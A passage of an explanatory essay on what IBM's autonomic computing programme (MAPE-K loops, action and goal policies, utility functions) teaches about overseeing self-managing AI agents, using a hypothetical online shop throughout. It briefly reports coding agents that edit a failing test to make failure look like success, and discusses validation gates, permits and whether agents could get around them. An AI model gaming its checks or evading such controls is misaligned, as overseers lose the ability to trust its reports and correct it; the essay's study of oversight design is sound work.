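# Lessons from autonomic computing for governing self-managing AI agents

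## What autonomic computing set out to do

Autonomic computing was a research and industry programme, begun by IBM in 2001, to build computing systems that manage themselves under high-level objectives from people. It focused on the systems that businesses ran on: web servers, databases, storage and the networks between them. Administrators installed, tuned and repaired these largely by hand, and IBM's researchers wanted software to take over most of that work, leaving people to decide what a system should achieve. People have since adopted a similar arrangement with AI agents, language models that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results, for tasks well beyond managing IT infrastructure. Anyone who hands a task to such an agent faces problems that the engineers of autonomic computing had already met: how to state a goal, how to keep automatic adjustments within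 bounds, how to check a system that keeps changing, and how to take back control.

Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, presented the idea in two speeches that later accounts sometimes confuse. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, date the first to 8 March 2001, before the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard University. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* (2001) announced that he would give the second on 15 October, at a conference for technology executives in Arizona, and issue a "manifesto" there. Kephart (2011), in the slides *Autonomic Computing*, dates the Harvard speech to October, but March is better supported because Ganek and Corbi give an exact day and wrote only two years after the event. The manifesto, IBM's *Autonomic computing* (2001), is the programme's founding document.

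### Too few administrators, and too little time

Horn argued in the manifesto that complexity had replaced chip speed as the industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers, and the internet was connecting such systems to one another. Hundreds of thousands of computing jobs were unfilled in the United States, and Horn expected demand for skilled workers to more than double in six years. He thought a billion people and millions of businesses could be online within a decade. Citing only "some estimates", he wrote that supporting them might require over 200 million computing workers, close to the whole population of the United States.

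The telephone gave autonomic computing a hopeful precedent. Early operators connected calls by hand at a switchboard, and as telephone use grew, people worried that there would never be enough trained operators. AT&T introduced automatic switching in the 1920s, and the shortage did not come. The comparison was still in use in 2008, when Huebscher and McCann opened *A survey of Autonomic Computing* with it. It shows that automation can prevent a labour shortage, but it is a poorer guide to the other difficulties of managing computer systems. A telephone exchange has one job, connecting calls, and both callers know at once whether it worked. Running a company's servers means trading speed against cost and cost against safety, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

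Horn also argued that no team, whatever its size, could manage these systems by hand. A single server could have hundreds of possible configurations, a company could have thousands of servers, and the right adjustment might be due within minutes or seconds. Ganek and Corbi added that operator error caused about 40 per cent of computer outages. They blamed systems that were too hard to understand and the pressure to decide in seconds, rather than poor training. This argument has held up better than the forecast because it does not depend on a shortage of administrators.

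Cost was another motive for autonomic computing. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* (2002) cited a University of California at Berkeley study in which the labour costs of running networked systems were three to 18 times the cost of the equipment. This affected IBM directly, because its services business was hiring about 15,000 people a year. In The New York Times's *Using Humans as a Computer Model* (2001), Horn said the industry could become more efficient only by taking "some of the people out". At a conference at IBM's Almaden laboratory in 2002, research leaders from most of the largest computer companies agreed with IBM about the problem, but Scientific American found less agreement about IBM's solution.

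### The nervous system as a model

Autonomic computing takes its name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing, digestion and body temperature without conscious effort. Horn gave the example of a person running for a train, who decides to run but doesn't have to calculate how much faster the heart should beat. He wanted computing to work the same way, with the owner of a system setting the goal and the system finding the means. IBM distinguished this from artificial intelligence as people then imagined it, stating in the manifesto's glossary that imitating human thought was not the primary objective.

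The metaphor is weak in one respect, because people don't choose their body temperature, whereas a company chooses its targets, changes them, and sometimes needs to find out why its servers did what they did. The last of Horn's eight characteristics of an autonomic system, and in his view perhaps the most critical for users, was that the system should keep its complexity hidden. David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was among those who disliked hiding a system's workings from its operators. Scientific American reported that he wanted something like the computer of the starship Enterprise, which engineers can open up and understand, and feared something like HAL 9000, the film computer whose unpredictable behaviour people can stop only by pulling the plug.

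### Four aims

IBM soon condensed the programme into four aims. Kephart and Chess, both at IBM's Watson Research Center, gave examples of each in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003).

Self-configuration means a system sets up its own parts from a description of what its owners want. In Kephart and Chess's example, a new component added to an accounting system learns what the system consists of and registers its own capabilities, and the other components adjust to it. Self-optimization is the continual search for better performance or lower cost. Databases such as Oracle and DB2 could have hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune, and Kephart and Chess expected future systems to experiment with their own settings and learn which worked.

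Self-healing covers the detection, diagnosis and repair of faults. Kephart and Chess illustrated it with a failed upgrade to the accounting system. The upgrade installs five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then examines log files and the dependencies among the modules, infers which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a software developer, who debugs it. Kephart and Chess intended this last step only for faults with no known patch. If a known patch matched the diagnosis, the system would install it and retest by itself.

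Self-protection means defending the whole system against attackers and cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others and local repairs cannot contain them. The example given for this aim is less detailed than the rest. In it, the system uses early reports from its sensors to act before the trouble spreads. Huebscher and McCann later widened the aim to include protecting a system from its own users, such as someone who deletes an important file by accident.

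The accounting system was imaginary, and Kephart and Chess wrote about autonomic systems almost entirely in the future tense. Some pieces of the vision already existed. Horn pointed to the internet, which routed data with little human direction, and to mainframes that worked 99.999 per cent of the time, all but about five minutes a year. By 2002 IBM was also building an experimental system called Océano, which spread tasks over a group of servers and tried to have machines ready just before customers needed them. But Horn admitted that joining such pieces into one self-managing whole, across every layer of a company's computing, was "not something we currently know how to do".

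### The parts, in an online shop

Three terms describe the basic design. A managed element is the server, database or service being managed. An autonomic manager is software that repeatedly monitors the managed element, analyses its condition, plans changes and executes them. A policy states the goals and constraints that people set for a system's actions. Kephart and Chess expected engineers to add managers to existing systems, so the managed element could stay much as it was, provided the manager had some way to measure and adjust it.

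A hypothetical online shop rents ten web servers at $1 an hour each, and each server can answer 100 page requests a second. The servers use a database that holds the shop's stock and order records. On an ordinary afternoon customers send 600 requests a second, which the servers handle easily. During a sale they send 1,500. The servers can answer only 1,000 of those, so a queue forms, pages slow down and customers leave.

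The web servers are the managed element here. The owners' policy is that pages should appear within two seconds and the servers should never cost more than $20 an hour. An autonomic manager measures response times, detects the queue, calculates that 1,500 requests need at least 15 servers, and rents five more. It releases them when the sale ends, and no one has to intervene at any point. The owners influence these decisions through the two limits they set beforehand and through anything they forgot to specify.

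IBM's ambitions for shops went beyond renting servers. Its manifesto describes a retail chain with hundreds of outlets, whose system reroutes goods to places where stock is low and orders more electric fans when a heatwave is coming. Horn thought a company should be able to tell such a system in everyday language to watch its competitors and, where they are beating it, adjust its prices and supply chain in response. Such an instruction leaves out a great deal, including a minimum price.

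### From collecting to advising to acting

IBM researchers proposed handing over control in stages. In Kephart and Chess's description, automated functions would at first only collect and combine information for human administrators. Later they would also suggest courses of action. Then they would make lower-level decisions and act on them, while people made fewer decisions, mostly at a higher level. Ganek and Corbi divided this progression into five levels, shown here with what each would mean in the shop.

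| Level | Who does what | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff look after each part separately | An administrator logs in to each server to see how busy it is |
| Managed | Tools gather the data in one place; staff analyse it and act | One screen shows all ten servers; the administrator decides to rent more |
| Predictive | The system recommends; staff approve | A message proposes five more servers; the administrator agrees |
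| Adaptive | The system acts, within agreed service levels | The manager rents the five servers itself to keep pages under two seconds |
| Autonomic | Business policy governs the whole operation | The owners state what the sale should achieve; the system settles the rest |

The largest change comes between the predictive and adaptive levels, when the system no longer needs a person's approval to act. Both accounts tie this change to better technology and to a change in people, which Kephart and Chess describe as growing "faith" in automation and Ganek and Corbi describe as growing comfort with the system's advice. Comfort is awkward to rely on because an administrator who has approved 200 sensible recommendations will feel comfortable with the next one and will probably read it less closely.

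### What AI agents have in common with these systems

Most current definitions of an AI agent are based on a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through the available tools, observe the outcome and repeat. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, emphasize that agents directly affect the systems they connect to, whereas earlier generative models produced text or images. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses a term from control engineering in its definition, calling an agent "a controller".

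An AI agent resembles an autonomic manager in more than name. Kephart and Chess described the parts of an autonomic system as software agents because those parts would act on their own initiative towards goals. Both kinds of system work towards a goal that somebody else has set, and both act, measure the result and act again, so an error in one round can carry into the next. The shop's owners could give an AI agent the same two-second target and $20 limit in plain English, and it too could read the response times, rent five servers and check whether the queue had gone.

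An AI agent could also do much more than the shop's autonomic manager, which can only change the number of servers. Reid and colleagues accept that rule-based automation has a loop of this kind, but they see generality as what is new about language-model agents. An agent with access to the shop's accounts might decide that the real problem is a slow database query and rewrite it, or remove the large product photographs from the site. Either change could be better than adding five servers, but the owners' two numbers don't cover changes of this kind.

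Autonomic computing and AI agents also have scarce human attention in common. IBM's administrators were too few and too slow for the decisions they faced. People who supervise AI agents often have time to look but still miss things, as figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest. In its manual mode, the agent asks permission before it runs a command, which puts the user in the position of the shop's administrator at the predictive level. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone proves little. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in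 a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to justify asking users less often. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, which is what one would expect if approval turns into habit.

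## The control loop inside a self-managing system

An autonomic manager works in a repeating cycle called the MAPE-K loop. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and for the knowledge that all four stages share. Kephart and Chess drew the loop in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* but explained it in only a few words. IBM soon defined what each stage passes on in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a set of slides from the programme's director of strategy and technology. Monitoring produces a symptom, analysis turns the symptom into a type of change, and planning turns that into a plan, which the execution stage carries out. The manager reads the state of the managed element through an interface called a sensor and changes it through another called an effector.

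### One sale, stage by stage

Suppose the shop's sale begins, and customers send 1,500 requests a second to ten servers that can together answer 1,000. The queue grows by 500 requests a second. The manager's sensors measure response times, request counts and database speed. The monitoring stage combines these readings, because one slow page is not enough reason to act. After a minute it records a symptom: pages take more than two seconds, traffic has risen by 150 per cent, and the database is answering at its usual speed.

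The analysis stage determines whether the system needs a change and, if so, what kind. Slow pages can come from too few servers, a slow database or a faulty software release. The database looks healthy and nobody has released new software, so the manager infers that the servers are overloaded and requests more capacity.

The planning stage divides 1,500 by 100, the load one server can handle, and gets 15 servers, which will cost $15 an hour, within the owners' limit. It also orders the steps: rent five servers, install the shop's software, test each machine, and only then send customers to it. The execution stage carries out these steps in two minutes. The manager then adds to its knowledge how long the servers took to start and how response times changed.

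Pages are still slow because the queue holds 90,000 requests by 10:03, assuming no customer has given up, and 15 servers can only keep up with new requests. In the next round of the loop, monitoring detects the same symptom, analysis finds the backlog, and planning adds five more servers, which brings the cost to the $20 limit. Once running, the new servers clear the queue in three minutes. A loop can correct a poor plan in this way if the manager waits long enough to measure the effect of its last change.

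| Part of the loop | Reads | Writes | One way it can fail in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Response times, request counts, database speed | A symptom | A good average hides a checkout page that takes nine seconds |
| Analyse | The symptom, past incidents, the owners' policy | The type of change needed | The manager blames the servers when the database is at fault |
| Plan | The type of change, prices, server capacity, the policy | An ordered list of actions | The plan covers new requests and ignores the queue |
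| Execute | The plan | Commands to the servers, and their results | Three of five servers start, and the manager counts five |
| Knowledge | The results of earlier rounds | Facts and rules for later rounds | The capacity figure is out of date |

Errors in the shared knowledge are hard to notice because every stage can work correctly and still produce a bad result. Suppose the shop receives 1,500 requests a second, and a new page design cuts what each server can handle from 100 requests a second to 75. A manager using the old figure still rents 15 servers, which together answer only 1,125 requests a second, so the queue grows by 375 every second. A wrong diagnosis can do more damage. If the database is the bottleneck, each new server sends it more queries and slows the shop further.

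### Thermostats, scripts and AI agents

A thermostat also measures and acts, but it compares one reading with one setting and has one response. A controller that worked this way in the shop would add a server whenever pages were slow, even when the database was the cause, because it would have no analysis stage. A fixed script can carry out a longer series of actions, but it follows the same steps whether or not they suit the situation.

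The simplest autonomic managers were close to scripts. Telford thought in 2004 that most customers still managed their systems with configuration settings and scripts, and he described the next step up, a manager with action policies, as a "declarative version" of the same thing. In his example, which applies to one type of server, the manager restarts an application if it stops while a certain service is running. The policy also has a business value of ten, so that the manager can weigh it against other policies. The example doesn't include finding out why the application stopped, so if the cause is a full disk, the application will probably stop again.

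In each cycle of an AI agent, software sends text to a language model, the model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next call. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) traces the structure of this cycle back to MAPE-K. The agent performs the same functions, but they are less separate. In a single call the model can interpret the readings, diagnose the cause and choose an action, which leaves no separate symptom or diagnosis for other software to inspect. The agent also uses tool calls both to check the length of the queue and to delete a server, whereas IBM gave sensors and effectors different interfaces. The agent's knowledge is mostly the text of the current session, which it loses afterwards unless it saves notes to a file.

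The shop's manager runs for as long as the shop does, whereas an agent usually stops when its model marks the task as complete, so an error can end the work early.

### Language models inside the loop

Engineers have also used language models as components of a MAPE-K loop. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys which stages the models could fill. For monitoring, models can turn free-form log files into structured data, detect anomalies and forecast demand. They can also add to the loop's knowledge, for instance by translating a written description of a system into a formal model. Most of the uses in the survey fall under analysis and planning, which it treats as one category. Under execution it lists only robots, which models can steer directly from camera images and instructions.

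The survey is better evidence of what these models could do than of how they are used in practice. Li and colleagues found so little work on them at the main conferences on self-adaptive systems that they drew on neighbouring fields. But the pattern matches what experimenters have built for servers, where a model works out what to do and ordinary code carries it out.

Zhiyang Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran an early test in 2024 and borrowed Kephart and Chess's title for it, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They had GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, manage Sock Shop, a demonstration online store that runs its catalogue, orders and payments as separate small services. They reduced the four stages to two parts, a planner and an executor. The language model was the planner and wrote commands for everything from taking measurements to making repairs, while ordinary software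 ran the commands and returned the results.

A single agent in charge of the catalogue carried out simple instructions, such as running three copies of the service, every time, and completed tasks that needed some planning 87 per cent of the time. The researchers then deliberately installed a broken version of the catalogue, overloaded its processor, or steadily increased its traffic. The agent correctly judged whether the service was meeting its targets in 74 per cent of checks, found the right cause in 50 per cent and repaired the fault in 25 per cent. When a second agent coordinated the agents of several services, these rates were 90, 50 and 42 per cent, and the system resolved the problem in six of nine trials. Neither arrangement ever coped with rising traffic, which is the problem the online shop faces in its sale.

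Zhang and colleagues ran only three trials for each fault, and their model is now far out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The individual failures are more informative. In one trial, the researchers asked the agent to reduce the catalogue service's processor use. The agent cut the processor time available to the service, which then stopped working. In two other trials, the agents misidentified why the catalogue was broken but still repaired it. Anyone who checked only whether the website was working again would have counted both as complete successes.

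*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses newer models and surrounds them with more conventional software. The paper tests this system on SWIM, a simulated website with at most three servers, each of which takes a minute to start. The system can add or remove servers, or leave optional content out of some pages to reduce the load. If responses take longer than 0.75 seconds, fixed rules take over. Otherwise a language model searches past records, tests a possible change on a statistical model of the website, and proposes an action. A verifier rejects any proposal that breaks a fixed limit, such as the maximum of three servers. Another language model, the meta-learner, analyses the results over time and rewrites the planning model's instructions. It might, for example, lower the server load that counts as dangerous from 90 per cent to 80.

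With GPT-5 as its planner, POLARIS scored 5,445 overall on the simulator, about 1 per cent more than the 5,378 that Cobra, the best conventional method, had scored in an earlier study. But it answered 6.2 per cent of requests late, against 3.3 per cent for Cobra. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, POLARIS scored lower than Cobra. These results don't support the claim by Pandey and colleagues that POLARIS "consistently outperforms" existing methods. The fairer conclusion is that a language model with suitable software around it roughly matched a method that had needed a detailed mathematical model of the website.

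The evidence that learning helps is stronger. When the researchers removed the meta-learner from the Gemini Flash version, its score fell from 5,294 to 3,904 and late responses rose from 6 to 18 per cent. Each decision took about 7.6 seconds. That is acceptable when a server needs a minute to start but slow for an emergency, which is why the fixed rules were useful.

### Keeping the manager apart from what it manages

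Separating the manager from the managed element let companies keep their existing servers and databases, and it also makes a system easier to govern. If every change to the shop's servers goes through one manager, the owners can log decisions and enforce a spending limit in one place. If the decisions are poor, they can replace the manager without rebuilding the shop.

IBM's researchers designed interfaces for this purpose. In Telford's architecture, the manager has its own sensor and effector, through which a higher-level manager can watch and direct it. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (White, Hanson and colleagues, 2004) describes interfaces for reading a component's logs, shutting it down, inspecting its current policies and sending it new ones. An administrator's authority could be partial, so that the shop's night staff, for example, could change only the rules for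 alerts. White and colleagues also banned back channels, meaning any communication between components outside their declared interfaces. Without that ban, a log of the manager's decisions could miss changes that reached the servers by another route.

Kephart and Chess thought the line between manager and managed element might eventually "melt away", leaving components with clear external interfaces and few constraints on what was inside. For agents that look after servers, this has mostly not happened. Sock Shop and the SWIM website were both separate from the software that managed them, and the researchers could have disconnected the language models and run the sites by hand. Boundaries have weakened instead within the manager, where one model now does the work of several stages.

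Some agents can also change parts of their own management. The POLARIS meta-learner edits the planner's instructions and thresholds. Its instructions permit only changes that the evidence clearly justifies, but the verifier examines proposed actions on the website, not these edits. Similarly, Macedo describes coding agents that edit a failing test instead of fixing the program. Here the program is the managed element and the test is part of the machinery that should judge the agent's work, so an agent with permission to change both can make a failure look like a success.

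Programmers have responded by building a second loop around the agent. Since June 2026 they have called this "loop engineering". Instead of prompting a coding agent at every step, a person writes a specification that sets out what starts the work, what the goal is, how to check the result, when to stop, and what to remember between rounds. The agent's own cycle of model and tool calls runs inside this outer loop.

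Macedo classified 50 such specifications from a public library. In 35, the main check was deterministic or applied a fixed rule, such as testing whether a command finishes without an error or a file follows a required format. Eleven relied mainly on a language model's judgement, and one on a person's. Only nine loops used one agent to do the work and another to check it, and 39 needed a person to start them, which an autonomic manager would not. These figures come from one researcher's reading of one catalogue, and Macedo did not run the loops to see how well they worked. Still, they suggest that programmers who let an agent plan freely want a check outside the model to determine whether the agent has finished.

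### A check between planning and execution

Most of the checks in Macedo's collection examine work the agent has already done. That is reasonable for a draft program, which a programmer can discard, but too late for an action such as deleting the shop's order records. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an executive architect at IBM in France, proposes a check before each action. He objects that MAPE-K leaves planning and execution "in the same plane of responsibility", so the software that plans a change can also carry it out. He considers this unacceptable when the planner is a language model, because its output is probabilistic. His design, AAM/5C (Autonomic Architecture Model with five capabilities), therefore adds a validation step performed by a separate component.

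In the shop, the language model would propose renting five servers. A policy engine, which applies written rules and always gives the same answer to the same inputs, would compare the proposal with the $20 limit and sign its decision. Another component would then issue a short-lived permit for that one action. A gate in front of the servers would check the permit and log the action before letting it through. If the model proposed 50 servers, the policy engine would refuse, and without a permit the gate would block the request. Irreversible actions would go to a person.

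Goujon's book presents a design but reports no measurements, and its figure of half a second for the whole authorization process is a target. The design guarantees that every action passing through the gate has a valid permit if the gate works correctly, the signing keys stay secret and the action carried out is the one the gate checked. Goujon leaves it to future tests to determine whether an agent could find a way around the gate. The policy engine can also reach a wrong decision if someone gives it false information about the state of the system.

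Goujon traces the compulsory checkpoint to the reference monitor, a 1972 concept for a small, tamper-proof program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. POLARIS had also placed a verifier between planning and execution ten months before his book, although it enforced only fixed limits. Pandey and colleagues suggested that formal proof methods could make this check more thorough. They never ran POLARIS without its verifier, so their experiments don't show how much the check contributed.

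IBM's original architecture allowed such a step. White and colleagues imposed no requirements on a component's internal structure, so a designer could put a validator between the planning and execution stages. They also required every component to reject requests that would violate its own policies. If the server rental service were such a component and limited each customer to 20 servers, it would refuse an order for 50, whatever the shop's manager had planned. People could also do the checking, as staff do at the predictive level Ganek and Corbi described.

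Goujon's criticism therefore applies more to the standard diagram of the loop, in which a plan goes straight to execution, than to the architecture around it. But he has identified a real gap. White and colleagues required components to check requests from elsewhere, but did not require an independent check on a manager's own plans. That mattered less when engineers had written the planning rules and could read them.

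A validation step can enforce only the rules that people have written. In the Sock Shop experiment, a rule setting a minimum amount of processor time would have stopped the agent from disabling the catalogue, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. The online shop's owners face the same problem if an agent tries to remove the product photographs, because their limits cover only speed and cost. Goujon's solution is a strict default: "where no policy applies, no agent acts". This would protect the photographs, but it would also stop the agent from rewriting the slow database query until the owners had written a rule allowing it. People use an agent instead of a simpler manager in large part because it can find such unexpected remedies.

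## Stating goals as rules, targets or utility functions

The form in which people write a policy partly determines how much it covers and whether it protects something like the shop's product photographs. Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh of IBM distinguished three forms at a workshop in 2004. Their diagram, which IBM Research (2011) reused in slides, shows a system in its current state with three possible actions, each leading to a different new state. An action policy is a rule that specifies which action to take when a condition holds. A goal policy describes the acceptable states and leaves the system to find an action that reaches one of them. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state, and the system looks for the state with the highest number.

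### One wish, written three ways

Suppose the owners want pages to load quickly during a sale, without spending more on servers than the speed is worth to them.

| Form | What the owners write | What they have to know | What the software has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action policy | If pages take over two seconds for a minute and the database is healthy, rent five servers | Which remedy suits which symptom | Whether the condition holds |
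| Goal policy | Pages within two seconds, for no more than $20 an hour | Which results are good enough | Which actions produce such a result |
| Utility function | Pages within one second are worth $60 an hour, within two seconds $50, within four seconds $20, and slower pages nothing; subtract $1 an hour for each server | What every result is worth compared with the others | Which result scores highest, and how to reach it |

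These policies can lead to different decisions. Say the sale brings 1,500 requests a second and no queue has built up. With 15 servers, pages would arrive in 1.8 seconds, and with 18 they would arrive in 0.9. Under the action policy, the manager goes from 10 servers to 15 and stops, because the condition no longer holds. Under the goal policy, 15 and 18 are equally good, and so is any number up to 20. Under the utility function, 15 servers score 50 − 15 = 35 and 18 servers score 60 − 18 = 42, so the manager rents 18.

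Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues (2004), in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, ranked utility functions above action policies (rules) and goal policies (targets). They objected that action policies require people to know a system's low-level details intimately, when autonomic computing was meant to spare them those details. Goal policies avoid this problem, but they sort states only into desirable and undesirable, so they don't direct the system to improve once it reaches an acceptable state. The ranking leaves out one advantage of action policies, that an administrator can read the rule and know what the autonomic manager will do.

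A goal policy also gives no guidance when every state is unacceptable. If 2,600 requests arrive each second, the shop needs 26 servers, and the manager has to miss either the speed target or the cost limit. The utility function gives 26 servers a score of 50 − 26 = 24 and 20 servers with an ever-growing queue a score of −20, so the manager would choose 26. That would cost $26 an hour, although the owners had said never to spend more than $20. A utility function lets the manager exceed any limit if the gain elsewhere is large enough, unless the designers keep that limit as a separate constraint.

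### How Unity turned the value of speed into servers

Walsh and colleagues tried out utility functions in Unity, a prototype data centre at IBM in which several applications shared a pool of servers. The people responsible for an application may know what a fast response is worth to them, but they are unlikely to know what a third server is worth. Unity's software therefore calculated the value of servers from the value of response speed.

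Each application has its own manager, and its owners give that manager a service-level utility function, U(S, D). This states the value of a level of service S, such as an average response time, when customers' demand is D. The manager also has a performance model, S(C, R, D), which predicts the level of service from the control settings C, the number of servers R and the demand. The control settings determine, for instance, how quickly the application admits requests from different classes of customer. With the servers it has at the moment, R_t, the manager picks the settings that produce the most utility:

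`C* = argmax_C U(S(C, R_t, D), D)`

Here argmax_C means the value of C that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The manager then repeats the calculation for every number of servers it might receive, with a forecast of demand, D′, in place of the current figure:

`Û(R) = max_C U(S(C, R, D′), D′)`

The result is a resource-level utility function, in effect a price list showing what one, two or three servers would be worth to the application. A separate program, the arbiter, collects these lists and divides the total stock of servers, R̄, to make the sum as large as possible:

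`R* = argmax_R Σ Û_i(R_i), subject to Σ R_i = R̄`

The arbiter needs no information about what the applications do, so engineers can add a new application without redesigning the arbiter. But all the owners have to express value on one scale, such as dollars. Managers adjust their settings within seconds, while the arbiter works over minutes, because moving a server between applications takes time.

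The main experiment ran two applications on three servers for 575 seconds. One was a simulated share-trading platform, worth nearly 1,000 points when its average response time was well below 30 milliseconds and almost nothing when it was well above. The other was a long batch computation. Its value was on a much lower scale and depended only on how many servers it had. The researchers had already measured the trading platform's response times with one, two and three servers at several levels of demand, spending 15 minutes on each measurement. They used the resulting table as the performance model.

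While demand was low, the trading platform had one server and the batch work had two. As demand rose, the arbiter moved a second server to trading. When demand rose so high that even three servers could not have kept response times low enough to have any value, the arbiter gave all three to the batch work. After the peak passed, it returned all three to trading, then released them again as traffic declined. Late in the run, the researchers raised the threshold from 30 to 40 milliseconds without stopping the system. The manager recalculated the value of each possible number of servers, and at the next peak three servers were enough to give trading some value.

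Unity adapted to changes in demand and to a change in the goal itself, although nobody had written a rule for either. But Walsh and colleagues presented only one typical run and did not test a goal policy or an action policy on the same workload, so they measured no advantage over either. They also did not account for the value lost while a server is being reassigned. They calculated results for a version with two classes of customer in one application but did not run it.

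The decision at the peak deserves more attention than it received in the paper. The trading platform lost all its servers when it had the most customers. This was the correct decision under the utility function, which valued very slow service the same as none, but a real brokerage might have disagreed. The shop's utility function has the same flaw. If the owners keep their $20 limit, and 20 servers cannot bring pages under four seconds, each server costs a dollar and earns nothing, so switching the whole shop off gives the best score.

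IBM's researchers continued with this approach. *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems* (Tesauro, Das and colleagues, 2005) compared two ways of estimating what servers are worth. One used a mathematical model of queues, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own decisions. In *Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions* (2007), Kephart and Das described how they built utility functions into commercial products and had to reconcile fundamental differences between the two products.

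### One mistyped value

Suppose the shop has five servers to split between two services, checkout (A) and product search (B), and each must have at least one. Checkout is worth 4, 7, 9 or 10 points an hour with one, two, three or four servers. Search is worth 2, 6, 9 or 11 points an hour with the same numbers.

| Servers for A and B | Value of A | Value of B | Total | Total if someone types 110 for 11 |
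|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 114 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 9 | **16** | 16 |
| 3 and 2 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 and 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

With the correct values, the arbiter gives checkout two servers and search three. The typing error makes it give search four and leave checkout with only its guaranteed one. The arbiter has still followed its stated goal exactly, and its reported score has risen from 16 to 114.

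On these figures the mistake loses only one point, because the split it produces is actually worth 15. When a sale begins, checkout becomes ten times as valuable, at 40, 70, 90 or 100 points for one to four servers. The best split is now four servers for checkout and one for search, worth 102. The arbiter still leaves checkout with one server. It scores that split at 150, but the split is actually worth 51. The mistake that did almost no harm before the sale now loses the shop 51 points, half the available value, on its busiest day.

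Kephart and Chess had warned of such cases in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They expected self-managing systems to reduce human error greatly, but also to "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". A wrong value in a policy affects every assignment that follows, not just one server. They added that policy errors would be very hard to trace because policies act indirectly. Somebody investigating the slow checkout would first find too few servers, then an arbiter working correctly, and only then, perhaps, an extra zero in the values for a different service.

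Kephart and Chess argued that people must specify goals correctly, and that systems must behave reasonably even when people do not. A system would give extra scrutiny to goals that were inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the resources available. If that failed, it would fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". In some cases, such as overload, it would explain the problem to its operators and offer alternatives.

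A plausibility check would catch the 110. Search gains four points from its second server and three from its third, so a gain of 101 from its fourth is suspicious. Typing 13 instead of 11 would also change the decision, by raising that split's total to 17, but the check would miss it because a gain of four looks normal. The owners could catch this error too by requiring each server to add less than the one before. But that rule would have rejected the trading platform's sensible values in Unity, where a second server was sometimes worth far more than the first. The guarantee of one server for each service is cruder and more dependable. It keeps checkout open whatever numbers people type, because it is not part of the utility function.

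### Finding out what people value

Specifying a goal correctly requires discovering what its owners want, which researchers call preference elicitation. Walsh and colleagues conceded that people would often find it hard to express their utility for the parts of a large system. IBM Research's slides list three sources of a utility function: a service-level agreement, a simple template, or elicitation from the people concerned.

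A service-level agreement, the contract between a provider and a customer, already contains payments and penalties. It covers only what the parties thought to price, though, and Walsh and colleagues also wanted a utility function to reflect such things as a data centre's reputation. A template reduces the job of writing a utility function to choosing a few figures. The trading platform's curve needs little more than a top value, a threshold and a steepness. But the owners then have to accept the shape of the curve, and the trading platform lost its servers at the peak because its curve was flat at zero beyond a certain delay.

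Asking people directly is more flexible, but the number of questions grows quickly. If the shop's owners care about speed, cost, failed orders and energy use, and each has five levels, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations to value. If each level has its own value and these are added together, the owners need to give only 20 values. Walsh and colleagues assumed that values add up in this way for their two classes of customer. This assumption prevents the owners from saying that fast pages are worthless when every order fails. Kephart and Chess thought psychologists would have to help find the balance between asking people too much and leaving them too few options.

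Another approach is to ask only for the values a decision requires. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) proposed this for data centres. Each application's manager would supply values when the arbiter needed them, instead of calculating them all in advance.

The arbiter can divide servers between the shop's two services without knowing every value. Suppose it knows all of checkout's values, but for search it knows only that one server is worth 2, that four are worth 11, and that extra servers never reduce the value. It can still calculate the most that each split could lose compared with the best alternative. That loss is 5 points if search gets four servers, 6 if it gets three, 7 if it gets two and 8 if it gets one. The arbiter then asks for the value of three servers, which is 9. Giving search three servers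 could now lose at most 2 points, less than any other split, so the arbiter can choose this split, which is in fact the best, without asking about two servers. Choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest is a rule that decision theorists call minimax regret.

Boutilier and colleagues, however, had the arbiter question software, to save computation. A software manager will give the same answer every time, but a shop owner may give different answers on different days, or may never have thought about the question. *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing* (Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues, 2005) took the work further, but choosing better questions cannot remove this difficulty with people. The method also doesn't check the answers. Suppose the value of four search servers is misreported as 110. The arbiter still asks what three are worth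 and gets the answer 9. It then calculates that giving search four servers totals 114 and that no other split can total more than 18, so it stops asking and leaves checkout with one server.

### Instructions in plain English

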